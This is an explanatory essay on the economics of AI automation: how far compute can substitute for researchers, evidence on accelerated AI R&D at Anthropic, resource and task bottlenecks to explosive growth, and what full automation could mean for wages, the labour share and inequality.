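The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour come from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the first of two models, the elasticity is 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

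Their second model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the best current models, which keep getting larger. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

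Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per employee. In the first model, these purchases would give an elasticity of two. But if each experiment also needs 100 times as much compute, companies run the same number of experiments per employee as before, even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. In the second model, the same purchases would give an elasticity of zero.

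The data cannot show which of these models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, as they acknowledge, so it partly produces the second result. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI have since described final training runs as only the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Dylan Patel's estimate that research takes five times as much compute as development also suggests that a third is far too low, at least for 2026.

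The exact ratio matters less than how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run can predict that run's result, a company can do a thousand tests with the compute of one such run. A fixed advantage like this would not change the condition for runaway growth. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the second model would overstate the shortage.

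### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

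The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

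METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR also reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders are therefore much better able to judge whether progress has sped up than why.

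Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If only software has accelerated, it must be advancing two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute has not accelerated, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

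Code output also supports this, but less strongly. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Kwa's estimate is lower than Cotra's partly because it covers only help with coding.

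If labour and compute were perfect complements, AI researchers could not have doubled the pace of progress without more experiments. Even with an elasticity of one half and equal weights, unlimited labour with fixed compute could at most double research effort, and a doubling is the bottom of Cotra's range for software. So either labour and compute are easier to substitute than the second model implies, or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

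*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli illustrates the effect with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Quadrupling both inputs would make progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. METR's finding on training compute does not refute this, because compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for the final training runs.

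The acceleration at Anthropic therefore does not establish that λ exceeds β. Adding AI researchers speeds up progress at first even in the case where the acceleration later dies out, and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year requires the speed-up to compound. If experiments are the limiting input, the speed-up can compound only as fast as Anthropic gets more chips for research, which it must divert from serving paying customers or buy by outbidding other companies.

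## Which inputs cannot be copied, and how far do they slow growth?

An economy with all the chips and robots it could use would still depend on things that factories cannot make, such as land. Some tasks might still need people, and some steps, such as testing a drug on patients, would take time however many machines there were. How much these limits slow growth depends mainly on whether other inputs can replace the scarce ones.

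### When only land cannot grow

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to a fully automated economy. Let W be the amount of land, standing for all natural resources, and let K be everything that saving can increase, including machines and AI labour. Leaving out the shrinking contribution of human workers, output is

Y = AK<sup>a</sup>W<sup>1−a</sup>.

Here A is the general level of technology and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of K. The elasticity of substitution is one, so extra machines can partly make up for scarce land, for example by building upwards.

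Land does not grow, so the growth rate of output is g<sub>Y</sub> = g<sub>A</sub> + a × g<sub>K</sub>. In a steady state, capital grows as fast as output. Replacing g<sub>K</sub> with g<sub>Y</sub> and rearranging gives

g<sub>Y</sub> = g<sub>A</sub> / (1 − a).

Today labour cannot accumulate either, so a is about 0.33 and output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. If machines replaced all workers and land earned 5 per cent of income, a would be 0.95 and output would grow 20 times as fast as technology. Jones and Tonetti find that productivity in American private business, after accounting for capital and labour, grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. At that rate, the formula gives annual output growth of 1.8 per cent with today's a and 24 per cent after full automation.

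The economy would take a very long time to reach 24 per cent. In the earlier example of AI units with a saving rate of 50 per cent, growth starts at 10 per cent a year. With land in the model and technology improving by 1.2 per cent a year, growth would reach only about 18 per cent after 50 years. If technology did not improve, growth would, unlike in the AK model, eventually stop, but only after capital had grown about 3,300-fold. For the first few decades, land matters much less than the saving rate and how productive the machines are.

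The formula takes technological progress as given, but a richer economy can also pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the two effects, using the low returns to research estimated for the economy as a whole. Growth then accelerates if a is above 0.68, so natural resources would have to earn almost a third of all income to prevent this.

### When nothing can replace the resource

The result is very different if the resource and machines are gross complements. Suppose the resource again earns 5 per cent of income at the start, but the elasticity of substitution is one half:

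Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/W).

The table compares the two cases while W stays at 1.

| Capital | Output, elasticity of one | Resource's share of income | Output, elasticity of one half | Resource's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 5% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 5% | 16.8 | 84% |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5% | 20 | 100% |

With an elasticity of one half, output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level, and the resource's owners end up with nearly all the income. Without this limit, an economy that doubled every 2.2 years would reach 20 times its starting size in under ten years.

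If the world were approaching such a limit, the share of income going to natural resources should be rising. Trammell and Korinek report that this share is below 5 per cent and not rising appreciably, which is good evidence that no essential resource is close to running out. It is weaker evidence about an economy that grows ten times as fast, because people would have less time to find new deposits and substitutes than the decades they have had so far.

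### How much energy and land are left?

Trammell and Korinek calculate that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply about 1/1,100, because they use a higher number for energy use and a lower one for sunlight. By either estimate, energy use could grow about a thousandfold, although nobody could cover every ocean and farm with solar panels.

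Land is a tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at 1.5 million square kilometres, out of 100 million that are habitable, so cities and factories could cover at most 67 times as much land as they do now. If each dollar of output kept needing as much built-up land as it does today, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would use all the habitable land in 16 years. People would probably object much sooner, because building on all of it would replace every farm and forest. Taller buildings and more productive factories would delay the limit.

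Waste heat could become a problem before people run short of sunlight. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, so a hundredfold increase in nuclear power and fuel use would warm the planet by about as much, even with no greenhouse gas emissions. Solar panels add less heat, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

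A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. At one doubling every 2.2 years, a pace that already accounts for poorer ores and slow construction, this would take about 15 years. Known resource limits would therefore allow a period of fast growth before ending it.

Economists may have overlooked a limit. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has become about 30 times as fast since the invention of farming, and that one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. Given that history, a statistical rule for rare events gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true probability is much lower, and a single past case is weak evidence.

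### Tasks that only people can do

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to improve take up more of it, a pattern now called *Baumol's cost disease*. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea to automation. In one of its examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two thirds of all income even when machines do almost everything, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

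A small calculation shows how such tasks can limit output. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one half, so that

Y = 1 / (the average of 1/X over all tasks),

where X is the amount of each task that gets done. At first people do one unit of every task, and output is 1. Machines then take over half of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, so 1/X falls to zero for those tasks. The average falls to one half and output doubles. If the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets two units of work instead of one, the average falls to a quarter and output quadruples.

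With 90 per cent of tasks automated, output can rise to at most 10 times its old level if workers cannot move and 100 times if they can. In general, if people still do a share f of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, the limits are f<sup>−σ/(1−σ)</sup> without movement and f<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup> with it. Both limits depend heavily on the elasticity, as this table shows.

| Elasticity between tasks | Half automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
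|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and their simplest calculation assumes that workers don't change jobs. Unlimited machines for all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of the economy's costs, would then raise output by less than a fifth. If the displaced workers could move into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by almost half. Erdil and Besiroglu find much higher limits on output because they let workers move and cite estimates of the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87.

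Both papers rely on studies of how capital has replaced labour in the past. Jones and Tonetti argue that these studies overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. As further support, they note that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power kept multiplying. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970, knowing how cheap computing would become, would have predicted only 2 per cent growth.

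That history shows what happens when machines get much better at tasks they already do, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when they take over new ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

### Why the gains could come late

When tasks are complements, automating the last few raises output far more than automating the first few. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and workers can move to the tasks not yet automated, going from 50 to 51 per cent automation raises the limit on output by 4 per cent. Going from 90 to 91 per cent raises it by 23 per cent, and going from 98 to 99 per cent quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that automation at a steady pace would produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end.

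However, these limits are calculated for an unlimited supply of machines. If AI only did nine times as much work as people, output could grow at most tenfold, even after full automation.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gave another reason to expect late and sudden gains. AI that can do only one of two connected tasks may save no time until it can do both. For example, Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI had to email Trammell and then hold a call about the same subject. A language model could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to learn its contents before the call, so it was quicker overall to write the email without the model.

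Jones and Tonetti simulate how slowly such gains might build up. In one version, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without any acceleration. The path looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or people are always needed for 3 per cent of them.

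In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income would become infinite before 2060, which no real economy could achieve.

The first version is probably too slow if AI can do many kinds of work that earlier machines could not. The second starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the long-run American rate. Both rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a measurement the authors call heroic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because its author expects automation to happen earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios.

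### Could physical work stay human?

The last tasks left to people may well be physical. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it to criticise Restrepo's assumption that compute can eventually do all essential work. If some essential physical tasks always require people, more compute cannot replace that labour.

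In Bara's model, physical and cognitive work combine with an elasticity of substitution of one. If the two have equal weights, and compute grows by 22 per cent a year while the supply of human physical work stays fixed, output grows by 11 per cent a year, which is half as fast as compute but still much faster than today's economy. If the elasticity were one half, output could at most double, however much compute grew.

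Bara assumes that machines can never do some physical tasks at any cost, but does not show this. People do those tasks with brains that, on Carlsmith's estimates, perform at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so the tasks require a finite amount of computation. If robots can do them at a high but finite cost, growing compute eventually removes the limit, as Bara acknowledges. Robots also need good hands and long practice, so a delay of years or decades is more plausible than a permanent barrier.

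### Why official growth figures could stay low

Real gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, could grow slowly even while factories produced far more goods. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of different goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on automated goods, whose output grows by 50 per cent a year, and half on human services, whose output grows by 1 per cent. GDP then grows by 25.5 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to a tenth after about five and a half years. GDP growth is then less than 6 per cent, although the output of automated goods still grows by 50 per cent a year.

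Trammell told Epoch AI that this could happen even after full automation. New products are expensive at first and make up little of GDP. Their share rises as they get cheaper and people buy many more of them, then falls once people have enough. At any time, GDP would consist mostly of products that are still fairly hard to make, so their growth would determine the official growth figure. Trammell thinks this could plausibly keep growth near today's rate for a while, but would find it strange if it did so indefinitely.

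Low growth of this kind partly reflects a real limit, because doubling the output of goods that people already have in abundance does not make them twice as well off. In Trammell's example of an economy that produces only horses, people would rather have ten horses than five, but perhaps no number of horses would be worth as much to them as what a middle-class American can buy today.

Ordinary measurement errors are a smaller concern. Statistical agencies can be slow to include new products, but Erdil and Besiroglu find that later revisions to GDP in rich countries are not consistently upward or downward. They think such errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth.

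### Knowledge that takes time

A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however many AI researchers analyse the results. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, an AI system that could design it instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. If enough patients volunteered, a company could still test many more drugs at once, so the number of new drugs each year could rise a great deal. The wait matters more when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

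Trammell makes a similar point about factories. More engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. Many growth models leave out this limit, so only the number of researchers limits how fast progress can be. The limit could rise, because one large AI system may coordinate a project better than thousands of separate people.

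Some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information from real economic activity, such as how a new machine breaks down in use. Progress would then depend on how fast the economy grew, and adding AI researchers would eventually achieve little. Factories could still build more copies of existing machines, so slow research would limit new products more than the quantity of old ones.

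Very fast research could also discourage investment. A company pays for an invention because it expects to profit until a competitor does better. If competitors overtake it within weeks, it may never recover the cost. Trammell sees early signs of this problem among AI companies, whose customers switch quickly when a rival releases a better model.

### Rules that keep people in the work

A government can create a human bottleneck by law. Erdil and Besiroglu's example is a ban on using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. Governments could also restrict large training runs or the use of copyrighted data. Even without such laws, companies might keep people in charge if they did not trust AI systems to do what they wanted.

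Suppose law or distrust keeps a quarter of tasks human and the elasticity is one third. Even if machines were unlimited and workers could move into those tasks, output could rise only eightfold. If that rise took 20 years, growth would average 11 per cent a year, well below the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu regard both assumptions as pessimistic but not impossible.

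They doubt that restrictions would last. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This example is only partly relevant, because Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines that they wanted. A country whose own voters do not want robots in hospitals could enforce a ban more easily, although it would give up income by doing so.

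### Low forecasts and the economy of 2026

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his figures and calculated 0.7 percentage points, as Jones and Tonetti recount. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 per cent higher on the first estimate and 7 per cent higher on the second.

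Acemoglu based his forecast on a task-by-task study of what language models could do at the time of GPT-4. The forecast is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 might have added to the economy. It does not cover full automation, and today's models can do much longer and harder tasks than those of 2023.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement about growth largely to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. But weak links do not rule out fast growth, since even Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. The forecasts differ mainly in how soon, if ever, machines can do the last essential tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Trammell thought growth would more likely than not become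 ten times as fast within 50 years.

Recent American growth has been strong but far from explosive. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, and its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 2.2 per cent.

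The upward revision of US third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent came partly from software. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new data on software prices. If software is cheaper than they thought, the same spending counts as more output.

Output per hour of work is a better measure of whether machines are making people more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated in early 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.2 per cent a year over the current business cycle, which is close to the long-run rate. Explosive growth would be obvious in such figures. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would rise by 6.8 per cent in a quarter, compared with 1.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

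## What happens to human wages and to the owners of capital?

When AI can do a job, the price of compute limits the wage, because an employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Suppose an AI system can do a bookkeeper's job using four chips. If a chip rents for $10 an hour, the machine costs $40 an hour, or $80,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. A bookkeeper who earns $50,000 keeps the job, because the machine is more expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the machine costs $16,000 a year, and no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than that.

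The ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay is the number of chips the job needs multiplied by the rent per chip. Better software lowers this ceiling, even when chips are scarce, by reducing the number of chips needed. If the job needed one chip instead of four, the ceiling would fall from $80,000 to $20,000, or to $40,000 if chip rents doubled because chips had become more useful. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's token prices roughly halved while chip rents rose by about half, so the ceiling can fall even as chips become more expensive.

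A person can also be worth less than the chips that would replace them. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, argues that firms will organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. A person in the middle of that process would delay every later step.

### Four answers about wages

Economists have modelled what happens when this ceiling applies to every job, and their results differ because they make different assumptions about the other inputs.

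| Model | Wages after full automation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Equal the value of the compute a worker saves | Compute and labour are the only scarce inputs |
| Korinek and Suh | Rise at first, then collapse | Automation outruns saving |
| Hanson | Fall as fast as computer prices | Computers keep getting cheaper, and all inputs together have diminishing returns |
| Trammell and Korinek, with land | May fall while output grows | Machines and people compete for a fixed factor |

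In the earlier example of Restrepo's model, 20 people could each assemble one unit of output, and a computer would need 3 units of compute to do one person's work. A unit of compute was worth 0.2, so each person earned 0.6. As the economy adds compute, each person still earns 0.6, but people's share of total income tends to zero.

Restrepo proves that total wages in this kind of economy can't end up lower than in an economy without AI. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce as people did before AI, so employers have to offer them at least as much as they would earn that way. The proof fails if production also needs land, because the group would have to outbid AI firms for it.

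The guarantee also only compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, so wages can still fall from a later peak. Before software could do assembly, an economy with 100 units of compute had more than it could use, so its 20 people received all 20 units of output, or 1 each. Once software could do assembly, their pay fell to 0.6 each. Restrepo finds that such drops are sudden when software is the constraint and gradual when compute is.

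In Korinek and Suh's model, automation can either raise or lower wages. The next table applies their production function to an economy with one worker, three units of capital and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
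| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

At first, machines take over some tasks and make workers more valuable in the rest. Once machines do 75 per cent of tasks, so few still need a person that a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. In one simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

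More capital postpones the collapse, so wages depend on how quickly saving adds capital compared with the speed of automation. With the paper's parameter values, and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages eventually grow by 10 per cent a year if machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks annually, and by 18 per cent if they take over 9 per cent. But if machines take over 14 per cent, wages grow by only 8 per cent, and above 18 per cent wages collapse. A government could raise wages by slowing automation, but if machines could otherwise do everything, it would eventually give up almost all of the economy's potential output.

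Korinek and Suh also find an exception to the rule that cheap compute lowers wages. When software suddenly can do a group of tasks, each new chip lowers wages as long as some people still do those tasks. Once everyone has moved to work that machines cannot do, more chips raise wages because they make that work more valuable. Bookkeepers who can become nurses might eventually gain from cheap chips, if machines cannot do nursing.

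In Hanson's model, wages halve every two years, along with computer prices. A salary of $100,000 would fall to about $3,000 in ten years. Investors keep adding machine workers as they get cheaper, and because the model has diminishing returns to all inputs together, each addition lowers what the next worker of either kind can earn. Hanson notes that pay could drop below what a person needs to live on. However, wages would rise with output if people insisted on some services from humans, and people who owned a constant share of capital would get richer even as their wages fell. In Restrepo's model, wages stop falling because the value of an extra unit of compute eventually becomes constant.

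Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources. In the earlier land example, if the combined number of machines and people grows 100-fold and technology stays the same, wages fall by 21 per cent with an elasticity of one and by 97 per cent with an elasticity of one half. Output still grows many times over in both cases. Better technology pushes wages up. With an elasticity of one and technology that improves by 1.2 per cent a year, wages rise as long as capital grows by less than 24 per cent a year.

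All four models imply that workers' share of income shrinks if machines can do everything. The models differ on the level of wages, which falls only if adding machines makes each unit of work less valuable. That seems likely in the long run because land is limited, but it could take decades if natural resources' share of income stays as small as it is now.

### Inequality without limit

If output grows much faster than wages, most of the gain goes to whoever owns the machines. In December 2025, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inequality would then increase indefinitely unless governments redistributed. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned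 less and the workers who ran them earned more. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality.

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer households mainly own homes, which an automated economy would have little use for. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of public shares, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

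Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families each own $1 million, which earns 20 per cent a year. The first reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the second reinvests half. After 50 years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for workers who had too little of it.

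Extreme inequality need not mean poverty. If output per person rose tenfold and a government shared 5 per cent of it equally, everyone would receive half of today's average income. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Dos Capital*, makes this point, but his more basic objection is that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital. AI systems that could hold property and invest better than people would end up with most of it. Trammell and Patel's forecast therefore depends on laws and control over AI as well as on economics.

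Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that owners' share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital grows without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn more than its loss of value plus the return savers demand, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must always earn more than 33 per cent of its value a year. If limits on land or energy ever push the return below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to its owners.

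Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than this example suggests. Most of the 30 per cent loss in value comes from new chips doing more for the same money rather than from wear, so the next dollar of investment also buys more computing. Land is a stronger barrier. But even if Albrecht is right about the endpoint, a labour share of 20 or 30 per cent would be about half of today's or less, and incomes would be much more unequal.

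### Would people still pay for people?

A different reply is that customers will want humans. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described to Patel a "relational sector" in which part of a product's value comes from a person's involvement. This sector could extend far beyond concerts to work such as medicine, where machines might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis while a person still explained the diagnosis and comforted the patient.

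Imas and colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. They bid much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI print did not change. People seem to have paid for a connection with the artist. Because the premium shrank when there were more copies, the experiment is better evidence that some human work will be expensive than that there will be a lot of it.

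Trammell gives the argument its strongest form in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), before arguing against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person hardly seems to favour human work. But L can't grow, because the number of people is fixed. With L at 1, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Eventually people have so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing.

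Trammell's main answer is that the goods in K will change. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would run out of uses for horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because companies invented so many other drinks, not because people stopped liking it. AI could speed up such invention.

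Human services also take up customers' time. If machine-made entertainment became much better, an ordinary play might not be worth an evening even if the ticket were free. People would also spend money on other things that stay scarce, such as beautiful beaches, and on contests like lawsuits and wars, where each side wants more than its opponent has. Trammell therefore expects the labour share to fall slowly towards zero, but accepts that a few sports stars or entertainers might keep it higher without helping anyone else.

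Saving strengthens this conclusion because people care whether a human serves them only when they consume, not when they invest in a robot factory. In Korinek and Suh's model, people save 56 per cent of output after full automation. Even if they spent four fifths of the 44 per cent they consume on human services, workers would receive only 35 per cent of income.

The history of new products gives good reason to doubt that human services will dominate spending, but people were still needed to make those products. Imas stresses that nobody has measured how much customers would pay to keep a person involved in most services, or how that would change as the alternatives improved. Any estimate of the relational sector's size is therefore largely a guess.

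### Capital anyone can build and inputs few control

Owners earn returns on capital that others can also build and rent on inputs that few control, and the two affect inequality differently. Anyone with savings can invest in more AI units like the one that costs $100,000 and produces $60,000 a year. If people can buy small shares in such units, a nurse and a billionaire earn the same return on each dollar, and the gap between them widens over generations because of how much each owns and saves. Rent on a uniquely good AI model, or on a data centre during a shortage, can make its owners rich within a year, and other savers cannot compete it away until they can build a substitute.

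Imas compares AI with electricity and social media. Every business needs electricity, but most of the gains went to the electricity companies' customers, while social media platforms kept much of the value they created. AI could be more like electricity if open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones. A saver in Nigeria could then share in the gains by owning a broad mix of the world's companies. That would not be enough if a few privately held companies kept the gains. Trammell is fairly optimistic about this, because privately held firms make up well under a fifth of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and the leading AI companies are likely to sell shares to the public.

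The distinction also matters for taxes. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, but Albrecht argues that workers would pay for it. Suppose savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax. A 50 per cent tax on returns means investments have to earn 10 per cent before tax, so firms build fewer machines. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where capital receives one third of income and nothing wears out, the capital stock eventually falls by 65 per cent and wages fall by 29 per cent.

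This objection is strong as long as workers need machines. After full automation, when machines simply add to what people produce, having fewer machines would slow growth but not lower wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, a 50 per cent tax on capital income after depreciation would cut growth from 18 to 8 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth but also worry that capital would move abroad. If capital earned 5 per cent a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country would need around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. If it earned 100 per cent a year, this would take at most a year.

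A tax on land rent does not drive land abroad or reduce its supply. However, it cannot raise much, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. A tax on consumption does not penalise saving, but on its own it would leave the ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

Scarce chips fall between land and ordinary capital. A tax on their scarcity rent would not remove any existing chips, but it would weaken the incentive to build more and could prolong the shortage. Ending the shortage would make chips cheaper, which would help AI's customers. It would also lower the ceiling on wages in jobs that AI can do, which could hurt the people who do those jobs.

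### The labour share in 2026

American workers' share of business income fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and is now the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

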